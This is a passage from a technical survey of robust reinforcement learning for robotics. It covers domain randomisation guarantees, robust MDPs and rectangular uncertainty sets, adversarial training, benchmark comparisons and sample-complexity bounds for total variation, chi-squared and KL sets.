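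For finite N, the proof does bound the probability that the measured log-likelihood differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. Turning this into a bound on the error in θ requires knowing how much the expected log-likelihood drops as the parameters move away from their true values. The proof shows only that this drop is positive, so it gives no convergence rate. Fickinger and colleagues retitled the paper *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* for ICLR 2026, and that version's abstract claims only the two consistency results.

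If the real system lies outside the simulator family, the fit approaches the distribution that best predicts the recorded transitions. This distribution minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. The fitted spread can then be misleading. Suppose that the simulator's noise variance is 0.01, the real noise variance is 0.05, and every recorded x is 1 or −1. The fit accounts for the difference by setting the variance of a to 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2), although the real a never changes. Training then varies a, when the simulator's actual error is in its noise variance.

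For this case, Fickinger and colleagues show that the gap is at most the policy's loss in the fitted model plus 4H²Δ, where H is the number of steps. Δ is the largest total variation distance between the real and fitted next-state distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. But their proof supports a smaller term, 2H²Δ. Even with the smaller term, if there are 1,000 steps and rewards are at most 1, the bound rules out no possible gap unless Δ is below 0.05%.

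The bound also matches the method poorly. Δ is a maximum over all states and actions, but the fit minimises an average over the recorded ones, so unrecorded states and actions may still make Δ large. The theorem treats training as taking place in one averaged model, whereas domain randomisation keeps θ fixed for a whole episode. The two kinds of training are equivalent once the spread has shrunk to zero.

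### Rates for linear systems with quadratic costs

For linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues do obtain rates. The engineer runs N experiments with random inputs and estimates the system by least squares. The paper compares three ways of designing a controller from this estimate:

- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Robust control builds a confidence region around the estimate and minimises the largest regret over it.
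- Domain randomisation draws systems uniformly from the same region and minimises the average cost.

The excess cost is the controller's cost in the real system minus the lowest achievable cost. For certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, the leading term of the bound is proportional to tr(W F⁻¹)/N, where W measures how strongly errors in each parameter raise the cost and F measures how much one experiment reveals about each parameter. Earlier work had shown that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. For robust control, the leading term is d·‖W F⁻¹‖/N, where d is the number of parameters. If errors raise the cost in only one of ten directions, this term is ten times as large as the one for the other two methods. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the difference is real, but they have not proved a lower bound for robust control that would confirm it.

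The result for domain randomisation depends on the width of P because the general bound includes a term 2·tr(VW), where V is the covariance of P. If the engineer keeps the same hand-set range as the data accumulate, this term stays constant. If P is instead spread over the confidence region, whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the term shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as fast as the rest of the bound.

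These bounds apply only when the number of experiments, N, is large enough. In the one-dimensional example, leaving out constants and factors common to the three methods, the proofs require about 3 × 10²⁰ experiments for certainty equivalence, 4 × 10²² for domain randomisation and 2 × 10⁸ for robust control. Fujinami and colleagues stress that these numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Robust control requires far fewer because one controller can stabilise every system with *a* between 0.3 and 1.8, so a rough estimate of *a* is enough.

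The simulations favour domain randomisation more than the proofs do. On a slightly unstable linear system with three states, Fujinami and colleagues compared the median excess cost of domain randomisation, robust control and certainty equivalence over 500 runs. The first two needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. With more data, the excess cost of domain randomisation fell faster than that of robust control and eventually matched that of certainty equivalence. In 100 runs on a nonlinear pendulum, domain randomisation again did better than certainty equivalence with little data and later converged at the same rate.

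The theory supports this advantage when data is scarce for robust control, but for domain randomisation it has only been observed. The proof cannot rule out a controller that does well on average over a wide region but very badly near the real system. The theorems also assume that the real system is linear. Fujinami and colleagues think a key reason domain randomisation succeeds in robotics is that it is robust to errors in the form of the model, but they leave such errors to future work.

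Finding the controller with the lowest average cost is a separate problem. The 2025 paper uses gradient descent, leaving out any sampled system that the current controller fails to stabilise, but does not prove that this converges. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie instead propose policy iteration, starting from a controller that stabilises every sampled system. At each iteration, their algorithm evaluates the current controller on every sampled system, computes one improved controller for all the systems together, and moves the current controller part of the way towards the improved one.

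Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie prove that a small enough step keeps every sampled system stable. Under a smoothness assumption, the average cost over the sampled systems also falls at each iteration and its gradient approaches zero. If the cost is also gradient dominated, meaning that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal cost, the gap between the average cost and its minimum shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per iteration. They assume gradient dominance, citing recent work that suggests it holds when the systems are similar enough.

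The stability result covers only the sampled systems, 50 in the pendulum example. The controller could fail to stabilise another pendulum from the same ±25% range. To certify the final controller, an engineer could test it on newly sampled systems, as with the 90 floors for the parcel robot. The algorithm also needs at least one controller that stabilises all the samples, which may not exist if the range is too wide.

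### Exploration learned in simulation

Sometimes no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the real system, and the transferred policy fails. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the simulator can still be useful if the robot can learn on the real system. Collecting informative data often doesn't require the precise movements that solving a task may need. For example, a policy trained with the wrong friction may push a real object clumsily but still collect data on how it slides.

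Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that the simulator's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε_sim in total variation, at every state and action. Transferring the simulator's best policy then loses at most 2H²ε_sim, where H is the number of steps in an episode. To reduce the loss below order ε_sim, the robot has to learn from real data. Collecting those data by running the transferred policy with occasional random actions can be very slow. The paper constructs two real environments, both consistent with the same simulator, for which this approach needs on the order of 2^H episodes.

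Their alternative trains a set of exploration policies in the simulator that together reach every relevant kind of state. On the real system, the robot follows one of these policies up to some step and then acts at random for the rest of the episode. A regression on the collected data produces a new policy, and the robot keeps whichever scores better in real trials, this policy or the directly transferred one. The random actions are necessary because states that cover the simulator's behaviour may not cover the real system's, and the proof shows that a short run of random actions can reach the missing states.

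The theorem applies to environments whose transition probabilities depend on d underlying features. It guarantees a loss of at most ε, which can be far smaller than ε_sim, after a number of real episodes proportional to d²H¹⁶/ε⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number grows polynomially with the horizon H, but H¹⁶ alone is larger than 2^H until H reaches about 109.

The theorem also requires ε_sim ≤ λ/(64dHA³), where A is the number of actions and λ, which is at most 1/d, measures how easily the simulated policies can reach every feature. With five features, 50 steps and four actions, ε_sim can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. At that accuracy, the 2H²ε_sim bound already limits the loss from direct transfer to about 0.001, out of a possible return of 50. In this example, the theorem therefore proves an advantage only when the loss must be below about 0.001.

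The difference was much larger on a real robot. When Wagenmaker and colleagues had a Franka robot arm push a puck, their method succeeded in all six trials and direct transfer failed in all six. If the two methods were equally good, a split this extreme in favour of theirs would have a probability of about 1 in 900. The theorem does not explain this result, because direct transfer would have lost almost nothing if the simulator had been accurate enough to meet the theorem's condition.

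## Training for the worst case in an uncertainty set

Domain randomisation maximises a policy's average return over P. In a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), the engineer instead declares a set U of transition models, called the uncertainty set, and applies the worst-case objective to it:

max over π of min over T in U of J(π, T)

A transition model T gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. J is usually a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea of optimising for the worst case back to at least 1973. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, made it practical. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits them with proving that dynamic programming, the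 standard method for ordinary MDPs, also solves robust MDPs if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions.

### The robust Bellman equation

Dynamic programming computes a value V(s) for each state, the best return achievable from that state onwards. In an ordinary MDP, V(s) equals the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The robust version adds a minimum:

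V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ_{s′} p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that U allows for action a in state s. Robust value iteration starts from any guess for V and repeatedly replaces the value of every state with the right-hand side. The literature describes the minimum as an adversary's choice of transition model.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and the values of the possible next states already include rewards and discounting. The risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The safe action always leads to a state worth 8.5. Under this nominal model the risky action is worth 9, so an ordinary policy takes it. Let U contain every distribution for the risky action within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the nominal one. The adversary can then move up to 0.1 of probability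 from the good state to the bad one, which lowers the risky action's value to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robust policy therefore takes the safe action, and the current state's updated value is 8.5. The next round of updates uses this value for states that lead to this one.

The robust policy switches to the safe action at a radius of 0.05, where both actions have a worst-case value of 8.5. Compared with the other action, the safe one yields 0.5 less if the nominal model is exactly right and 0.5 more if the true probability of success is 0.8.

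Repeated updates converge because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the next-state values change by at most e, the expected value of every action changes by at most γe under every model, and so do the minimum and the maximum. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 688 rounds, the same as in an ordinary MDP. But every robust update requires solving an optimisation problem, which can take too much computation in practice, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

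### Rectangularity

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the true worst case only if the adversary can choose each next-state distribution independently of the others, a property called (s, a)-rectangularity. The weaker s-rectangularity requires independence between states but allows one choice to affect all the actions in a state. A set is s-rectangular if exchanging the transitions of any two of its models, at any selection of states, always produces another model in the set.

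Independence makes the problem tractable because it turns the adversary's task into an ordinary MDP. For a fixed policy, this MDP has the same states, and the adversary's action in each state is to choose a distribution, with the aim of minimising the return. Dynamic programming finds a model that is worst from every starting state at once. Since the best strategy in an ordinary MDP needs no memory, an adversary who changed the model at every step could do no more damage than one who fixed it at the start. The guarantee for a memoryless policy therefore also covers friction that varies during an episode.

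Grand-Clément proves that if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, closed and convex, some memoryless policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones, though it may have to randomise. In one of his examples, the first action succeeds with probability p and yields a reward of 1 if it does, while the second succeeds with probability 1 − p and yields 2. A failed attempt leaves the agent where it was, and γ is 0.5. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, a memoryless policy that always takes the same action guarantees a return of only 0, since that action may always fail. Choosing the first action with probability about 0.73 at each attempt, and the second otherwise, guarantees a return of about 0.85.

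Convexity also affects whether memory is useful. Another of Grand-Clément's examples resembles the machine with two buttons. Every second step, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1. If the set contains only two models, each with one action that always works and one that never does, a policy with memory can learn which action works from its first attempt. With γ = 0.9, it guarantees a return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best memoryless policy. Making the set convex adds models between these two, including one in which each action works half the time. In that model there is nothing to learn, and every policy earns 2.37. Making the set convex for mathematical convenience can therefore remove the benefit of memory on which domain randomisation relies.

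### The cost of independent worst cases

When one physical parameter affects every transition, a rectangular set includes models that no single value of that parameter could produce. Suppose the parcel robot has to brake once and then make one sharp turn. On a slippery floor, it brakes in time with probability 0.6 and always completes the turn. On a high-friction floor, it always brakes in time but tips over in the turn with probability 0.4. Its chance of success is therefore 0.6 on either floor. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the slippery floor for braking and the high-friction floor for turning, so the calculated worst-case chance of success is 0.36.

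Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, measured this loss on a simulated drone flying in uncertain wind. They sampled 200 wind conditions and computed policies in two ways. The first method recorded the lowest and highest probability of each transition across the samples and treated the resulting intervals as independent, although, as they point out, wind may push the drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. The second method kept each wind condition intact and improved a single policy step by step on whichever sample was currently worst.

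| Wind distribution | Guaranteed success, independent intervals | Guaranteed success, intact samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.065 | 0.195 |
| "x-neg" | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| "y-pos" | 0.050 | 0.444 |

Computing with the intact samples took 16 to 26 hours, compared with less than four minutes for the intervals. Rickard and colleagues did not prove that their method converges. The intervals also cover many more models than the 200 samples. On several other problems, including a model of a consensus protocol, the two methods gave almost identical levels. Treating transitions as independent weakens the guarantee mainly when the worst cases for different transitions require conflicting values of the same parameter.

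Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so it is widely thought that no efficient algorithm can solve every case. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the hardness result for robust MDPs, which holds even for convex uncertainty sets, to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to the start. The agent has only one action and earns 1 each time it is at the starting node. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the network's links, but the probabilities leading into each node must sum to 1, so its choices at different nodes depend on one another. The return is lowest if the agent always takes as many steps as there are nodes to get back to the start, and the adversary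 can arrange this only if the route exists. Computing the worst case therefore determines whether the route exists. Schnitzer and colleagues note that finding an optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard even for two fully known environments.

If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, the robust Bellman equation gives the worst-case value for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This value is a lower bound on the worst case in the original set, but it can be as pessimistic as the 0.36 in the braking example. Grand-Clément describes rectangularity as, in some sense, the weakest assumption under which dynamic programming gives the exact answer.

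### Choosing the set

The guarantee covers every model in U and any mixture of them, but no model outside U. For example, the calculation with radius 0.1 gave the risky action a guaranteed value of 8, but the action is worth only 7 if its true probability of success is 0.7, which is outside U.

The shape of the set matters as much as its radius. The example treated the safe action as exactly known. If the same total variation radius applied to that action, the adversary could send the agent to the state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The safe action would then be worth 7.65, and the robust policy would take the risky action instead. A set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal model would leave the safe action at 8.5, because it allows only next states that have positive probability under the nominal model. Neither set is correct in general, so the engineer has to decide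 whether the safe action could lead to the state worth 0.

Data can help set the radius. If a procedure for building U from recorded transitions includes the true model with probability 95%, the resulting robust policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case with probability at least 95%. To build such a set, Schnitzer and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each transition probability and divide the permitted chance of error among all the unknown transitions. With 1,000 unknown transitions and 99% confidence overall, each interval can have at most a 0.001% chance of being wrong. This makes the intervals wider and the policy more cautious.

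### Adversaries and worst fractions in deep learning

Robust value iteration updates every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Deep-learning methods replace the exact minimum over the uncertainty set with an approximation that a neural network can learn or a simulator can sample.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL; Pinto and colleagues, 2017) trains a second network to disturb the robot with forces of limited strength. This network is rewarded for whatever the policy loses, and the two are trained alternately. According to *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), this concentrates experience on the policy's current weaknesses. Because the disturbance network can choose a new force in every state, RARL is pessimistic in much the same way as a rectangular uncertainty set.

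A trained adversary finds harmful disturbances but may miss the most harmful one. The policy's return against it is therefore only an upper bound on the true worst-case return, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound. In the earlier example, suppose the adversary has only learned to move 0.04 of probability. The risky action then appears to be worth 8.6, and the policy chooses it although its true worst-case return is 8. Training may also fail to converge. Suppose there are two models and a different action works in each. The adversary can switch models whenever the policy switches actions, and both may keep switching without reaching the optimal randomised policy.

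EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses sampling instead of a second network. It runs the policy in many simulators drawn from a distribution and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns, such as the bottom 10%. This approximates the conditional value at risk.

Conditional value at risk is a worst case over distributions. A policy's average over the worst 10% of environments under P equals its lowest average under any distribution Q that makes no environment more than ten times as common as it is under P. In the garage from the earlier example, oily floors are eight times as common as under P, so Steady's average there is at least 0.50, its average on the worst 10% of floors under P. The bound does not cover environments outside the support of P, and it requires the exact average rather than an estimate from training episodes.

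Robust meta-reinforcement learning uses similar objectives to train a policy across many sampled environments. Some versions maximise performance in the worst training environment, and others maximise average performance over the worst share of them. Schnitzer and colleagues knew of no such algorithm with a guarantee for unseen environments. The drone results show that a policy can score lower in a new environment than in any training environment. With uniformly distributed wind, the policy of Rickard and colleagues reached the 0.195 level in all 200 sampled wind conditions, but in two later tests it fell below that level in about 8% and 9% of newly sampled conditions.

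### Regularisation as a worst case

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective. For some uncertainty sets, the worst-case value is exactly the nominal value minus such a penalty. With a total variation radius ρ, the adversary moves probability ρ from the best next state to the worst, provided the best has at least that much probability, so the expected value drops by ρ times the difference between their values. For the risky action this gives 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, without a search over distributions. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) uses regularisation to speed up policy iteration, another form of dynamic programming, for robust MDPs.

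When rewards are uncertain, training for the worst case can amount to adding a penalty on the policy. Suppose the estimated rewards for two actions are 9 and 8.5, and an adversary can change the pair by a total Euclidean distance of 1. The worst-case average reward is then the average estimated reward minus the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. Always taking the first action guarantees 9 − 1 = 8. Choosing each action half the time guarantees 8.75 − 0.71 = 8.04, so spreading probability over the actions protects slightly against errors in either reward.

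Such an identity holds for one particular uncertainty set, and the size of the penalty determines its radius. Many deep-learning methods instead add a penalty because it works in tests, such as one that keeps the policy's actions similar when its observations change slightly. Unless someone identifies the matching uncertainty set, the penalty gives no guarantee about changed dynamics.

### Theorems that survive the approximations

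The theorem on evaluating a fixed policy remains the most applicable, because it does not depend on how the policy was trained. For a finite model with a rectangular uncertainty set, robust dynamic programming gives a true lower bound on the return of any memoryless policy. Schnitzer and colleagues used this method to certify policies, including ones from robust meta-reinforcement learning, on models with up to about 81,000 states.

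The convergence proof carries over to neural networks only if their approximation error is bounded in every state and every round. If the error is at most e, the network's values eventually come within e/(1 − γ) of the correct ones, which is 100e for γ = 0.99. Training measures the error only in the states it visits, so it doesn't provide this bound in other states. The theorem on optimality does not carry over, because gradient training may find neither the best policy nor the worst model.

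### Benchmark results

Few theorems cover the deep-learning methods, so researchers compare them by experiment. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) provides more than 60 tasks with disturbed observations, actions, rewards or dynamics, and reports that current algorithms have clear deficiencies.

In a broader comparison, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control tasks. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and kept the policies fixed during testing. They scaled the scores so that two reference returns for each task correspond to 0 and 100. Both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew, and the robust methods' lead over the standard ones fell from 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels to 5.1 at the most severe.

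These figures do not isolate the benefit of worst-case training, because the robust group also includes domain randomisation and methods that generate extra training data. The score also averages over disturbances instead of taking the minimum, so a method that improves only its worst result could barely raise its score.

Methods also did not reliably do best under the type of disturbance they were designed for. A method trained against disturbed observations led under both observation and action disturbances. A version of domain randomisation led under changed dynamics and delayed actions, ahead of RARL, which also targets dynamics. That lead does not show that averaging is better than worst-case training, because the two methods used different learning algorithms, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gains to the strength of the underlying algorithm.

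When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, the strongest online method and the strongest method trained on fixed data each fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Methods could also perform a task well but unsafely. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a drawer, domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that penalises uncertain safety costs, both reached 99.6% performance. SPiDR kept 84% of its episodes within the limit on joint-related costs, while domain randomisation kept none.

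## How much data a robust policy needs

Robust dynamic programming takes the uncertainty set as given. In practice, an engineer usually declares only the shape and radius of the set, and has to estimate the nominal model at its centre from observed transitions. The sample complexity of robust reinforcement learning is the number of transitions from the nominal environment that an algorithm needs in order to find, with confidence 1 − η, a policy π̂ such that

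V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ ε for every starting state s

Here V^π̂(s) is the worst-case return from s of π̂ over the declared set, and V*(s) is the highest worst-case return any policy achieves from s. The tolerance ε is in units of return and is not a violation risk.

The radius, ρ, stays the same however many transitions the engineer collects, whereas the sets of Schnitzer and colleagues cover estimation error and so shrink as data accumulate. More transitions from a simulator locate the centre of the set more precisely, but no number of them can show whether the set contains the real system. The bound also limits only the shortfall from the best worst-case return, which may itself be low.

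### Three sources of data

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, distinguish three settings. With a generative model, the learner can choose any state and action and observe a next state, any number of times. With offline data, it has a fixed record of transitions that an earlier policy collected. In online learning, it starts each episode from an initial state and can observe other states only by reaching them.

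With a generative model, the learner can draw N next states for each state-action pair and use the observed frequencies as the nominal model. It then runs robust value iteration on the set of radius ρ around that model. With S states and A actions, the sampling takes N·S·A transitions.

Offline data may contain few examples of some state-action pairs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the factor SA in their bounds then becomes 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data that comes from the rarest pair. With 1,000 pairs, evenly spread data give 1/μ = 1,000, but if one pair makes up a millionth of the data, the bound is a thousand times larger. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) uses a less demanding measure of coverage, which compares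 the data only with the pairs that the best robust policy visits under any model in the set.

Online learning can fail to find an optimal robust policy, however many episodes it runs. Suppose the parcel robot never enters a side corridor in training, but the declared set lets it slide into one with probability 0.1. In the corridor it must turn left or right, and only one direction leads out. A robot that knows the correct turn always succeeds. As at the glossy strip, the training data are the same whichever turn is correct, so in one of the two cases the learned policy has a worst-case success probability of at most 0.95. With a generative model, the learner could find the correct turn by placing the robot in the corridor and trying each direction once.

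Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove a general version for total variation sets. For any algorithm there is an environment in which the total shortfall over K episodes of H steps is at least of order ρHK, so the average shortfall per episode does not approach zero. They avoid the problem by assuming that the best worst-case return from some state is zero. The adversary then moves probability to a state that is worth nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to learn there. The corridor would meet this assumption if both turns were dead ends. Under the assumption, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH²·min{H, 1/ρ}/ε² episodes. At radius zero this equals SAH³/ε², the best possible rate for an ordinary MDP.

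The same difficulty arises in a milder form when training reaches some states only rarely. For example, a robot passes up to 20 junctions. At each one, whatever it does, it slides to the exit with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues to the next. After the last junction it must choose between two doors, one of which leads out. In training it reaches the doors in about one episode in a million. If the uncertainty set lets the probability of continuing rise to 1 at every junction, the robot always reaches the doors in the worst case. He et al. call the largest such ratio between worst-case and nominal visits the supremal visitation ratio, C_vr. Here C_vr is about a million, and the robot needs about a million episodes to see the doors even once. Each additional junction doubles both numbers. He et al. prove that the amount of data online learning needs must grow with C_vr, and exponentially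 with the horizon in some environments.

### Total variation and chi-squared sets

Shi and colleagues assume a generative model and discounted returns, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an ordinary MDP requires SAh³/ε² transitions. For a total variation set, Shi and colleagues prove that the requirement is

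SAh² · min{h, 1/ρ} / ε²

They prove that their algorithm achieves this rate (the upper bound) and that no algorithm can beat it on every problem (the lower bound). The rate is never larger than the ordinary one, and it is smaller once ρ exceeds 1/h.

The chi-squared divergence of a model from the nominal one is the average squared relative change in the transition probabilities. For uncertainty sets based on this divergence, the upper bound on the number of samples needed is SAh⁴(1 + ρ)/ε². The lower bound is of the same order when ρ is about 1, so robust learning then needs about h times as much data as ordinary learning.

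The table compares the rates for 100 states, 10 actions, h = 100 and ε = 1, with a largest possible return of 100. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) set, the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001. At the radii used, the total variation set contains both the chi-squared and KL sets.

| Uncertainty set | Radius | Sufficient (billion transitions) | Necessary (billion transitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
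| None (ordinary MDP) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.04 | 104 | 3.4 |
| KL | 0.02 | 157 | 2.0 |

A smaller uncertainty set can therefore require more data than a larger one that contains it. The omitted constants could change these figures, but at fixed radii the ratio of the chi-squared lower bound to the total variation rate grows as h², so the chi-squared set requires more data when the horizon is long enough.

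Total variation sets require relatively little data because the adversary makes the values of all starting states similar. At every step, whatever the current state, it can move probability ρ to the worst state, so returns from two starting states can differ only until the first such move, which comes after about 1/ρ steps on average. Shi and colleagues prove that a policy's worst-case returns from different states differ by at most 1/(γ·max{1 − γ, ρ}). This is about 10 in the example, whereas ordinary returns can differ by up to 100. The smaller range reduces the effect of sampling errors in the transition probabilities on the estimated values. But the worst-case return being optimised is also lower, and as ρ approaches 1, later rewards hardly depend on the policy, so there is little left to learn.

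Chi-squared sets magnify errors in the estimated probabilities of rare events. If an event has nominal probability p, the adversary can raise it to p + √(ρp(1 − p)). With ρ = 1 and p = 0.0001, this is about 1%, a hundred times the nominal value. In 10,000 samples, such an event has a 37% chance of never occurring, in which case every model in the estimated set gives it zero probability. If it occurs four times, its estimated worst-case probability is about 2%. A total variation set of radius 0.1 raises the same event's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1001, and if the sample misses the event, that figure changes by only 0.0001.

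### KL sets

The difficulty with rare events also affects KL sets, and early bounds for them contained a factor of e^h, which is about 10⁴³ for h = 100. Later work replaced it with a factor of 1/p, where p is now the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, reduced the bound further. For a radius of at most 1, their upper bound is

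(SAh³/ε²) · (1 + min{e^(ρ/p), √ρ/p} + h√ρ)

In the example, this bound gives the 157 billion transitions in the table, compared with 100 trillion for the best earlier bound. When ρ is below both p and 1/h², the expression in the second pair of brackets is at most a constant, and the rate is the same as for an ordinary MDP.

Once the radius ρ reaches ln(1/p), which is 6.9 for p = 0.001, the adversary can make any possible next state certain. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, so the learner only has to find out which next states are possible. Wang and colleagues show that this takes on the order of SA/p transitions, or one million in the example, whatever the tolerance. The resulting policy is extremely cautious because it treats a one-in-a-thousand accident as if it could happen every time.

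### Disputed rates for online learning

In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) claim an online rate for chi-squared sets that does not depend on C_vr. Their optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated worst-case value of actions it has rarely tried. They give an upper bound of SAH⁵(1 + ρ)/ε² transitions and a lower bound of the same order. They argue that rarely visited states are a problem for total variation sets but not for chi-squared or KL sets.

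The junction example contradicts this upper bound. A chi-squared radius of 1 is exactly enough to raise a probability from 1/2 to 1. Each additional junction doubles the number of episodes needed to see the doors. But it adds only one state and one step, so the claimed bound grows only polynomially. The rate therefore cannot hold for all environments without some limit on C_vr. Online results have needed correction before. Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues each report errors in earlier proofs by another group.

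For KL sets, the upper bound of Ghosh and colleagues contains the factor e^(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for a horizon of ten steps, while their lower bound has no exponential factor. In tests on a gambling problem and a small grid world, their algorithm had lower robust regret than the algorithm of He and colleagues. These tests show that the method can work on small problems, but not how the amount of data it needs grows with the horizon.

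### Learning from one trajectory, average rewards and constraints

The algorithms above estimate a full transition model, which requires storing about S²A numbers. Q-learning stores only one value for each state-action pair and updates a value after every transition. In a robust problem, the observed next state comes from the nominal model, but the update requires a sample from the worst model in the set. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) solves this for total variation sets by replacing some observed next states that have high estimated values with a fixed state. The method learns from a single long trajectory, but the policy that generates the trajectory must visit every state-action pair often enough.

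Jiao and Li's bound is h times the best possible rate for model-based methods, and they think this factor is unavoidable for Q-learning. The bound applies to the error in the estimated action values, not the shortfall of a policy. By the standard conversion, a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate can lose up to 2h times that error. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 with h = 100, the estimates must be accurate to within 0.005, which makes the main term of the bound 40,000 times larger than it would be for estimates accurate to within 1.

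For machines that run continuously, the long-run average reward per step may be a better objective than a discounted return. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the data needed for total variation sets of radius ρ. The bounds depend on the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can change the total reward relative to the long-run average. The span is B₀ for the nominal problem and B_ρ for the robust one. The worst case lowers the best average reward by at most ρB₀, so if the tolerance ε is larger than ρB₀, an ordinary optimal policy is good enough and robustness requires no extra data. With ρ = 0.01, B₀ = 20 and B_ρ = 100, this threshold is 0.2. The factor multiplying SA/ε² is 20 at a tolerance of 0.3 and 120 at a tolerance of 0.1.

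A constraint can make memoryless policies suboptimal. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, study problems in which the worst-case total of a second quantity, such as time spent in safe states, must reach a threshold. In their example, the agent first passes through one of two states, one worth a unit of reward and the other a unit of safety. At the end it can choose a unit of either. An agent that remembers its route takes whichever unit it lacks and gets one of each under every model. A memoryless policy has to prepare for different worst cases for reward and safety, and loses at least ρ. Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining safety requirement to the state.

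They state one rate for total variation, chi-squared and KL uncertainty sets. This rate probably omits factors that depend on the radius or p, because an unconstrained problem is a special case of a constrained one, and the data it needs can grow with the radius or with 1/p.

The next table lists recent results as numbers of transitions, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The rows for Lu et al., He et al. and Ghosh et al. concern online learning, and the others assume a generative model unless stated otherwise.

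| Result | Set | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | KL, 1/h ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | SAh³(1 + min{e^(ρ/p), √ρ/p} + h√ρ)/ε² | SAh³·max{1, hρe^ρ, ρ²/(hp)}/ε² |
| Jiao and Li, one trajectory | Total variation | h³·min{h, 1/ρ}/(με²), plus a term for how slowly the trajectory mixes | Only the general model-based rate |
| Yang and colleagues, average reward | Total variation | SA·min{B₀, B_ρ}/ε², plus SAρB_ρ²/ε² if ε is below about ρB₀ | Same |
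| Ganguly and Ghosh, constrained | All three | SAH⁵/ε² | None given |
| Lu and colleagues | Total variation, worst state worth 0 | SAH³·min{H, 1/ρ}/ε² | Ordinary rate at ρ = 0 |
| He and colleagues | Total variation, chi-squared | C_vr·S³AH⁵/ε² | Grows in proportion to C_vr |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Chi-squared | SAH⁵(1 + ρ)/ε² (contradicted by the junctions) | Same, as claimed |
| Ghosh and colleagues | KL | SAH⁵e^(2H²)/(pρ²ε²) | No exponential factor |

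### Continuous states and neural networks

These bounds apply to finite tables of states and actions. A robot with six state variables, each divided into 20 intervals, has 64 million states. With ten actions and the total variation rate from the numerical example, a robust policy would need 64 trillion transitions, which would take two years to simulate at a million per second. Dividing the variables into intervals would also introduce further errors.

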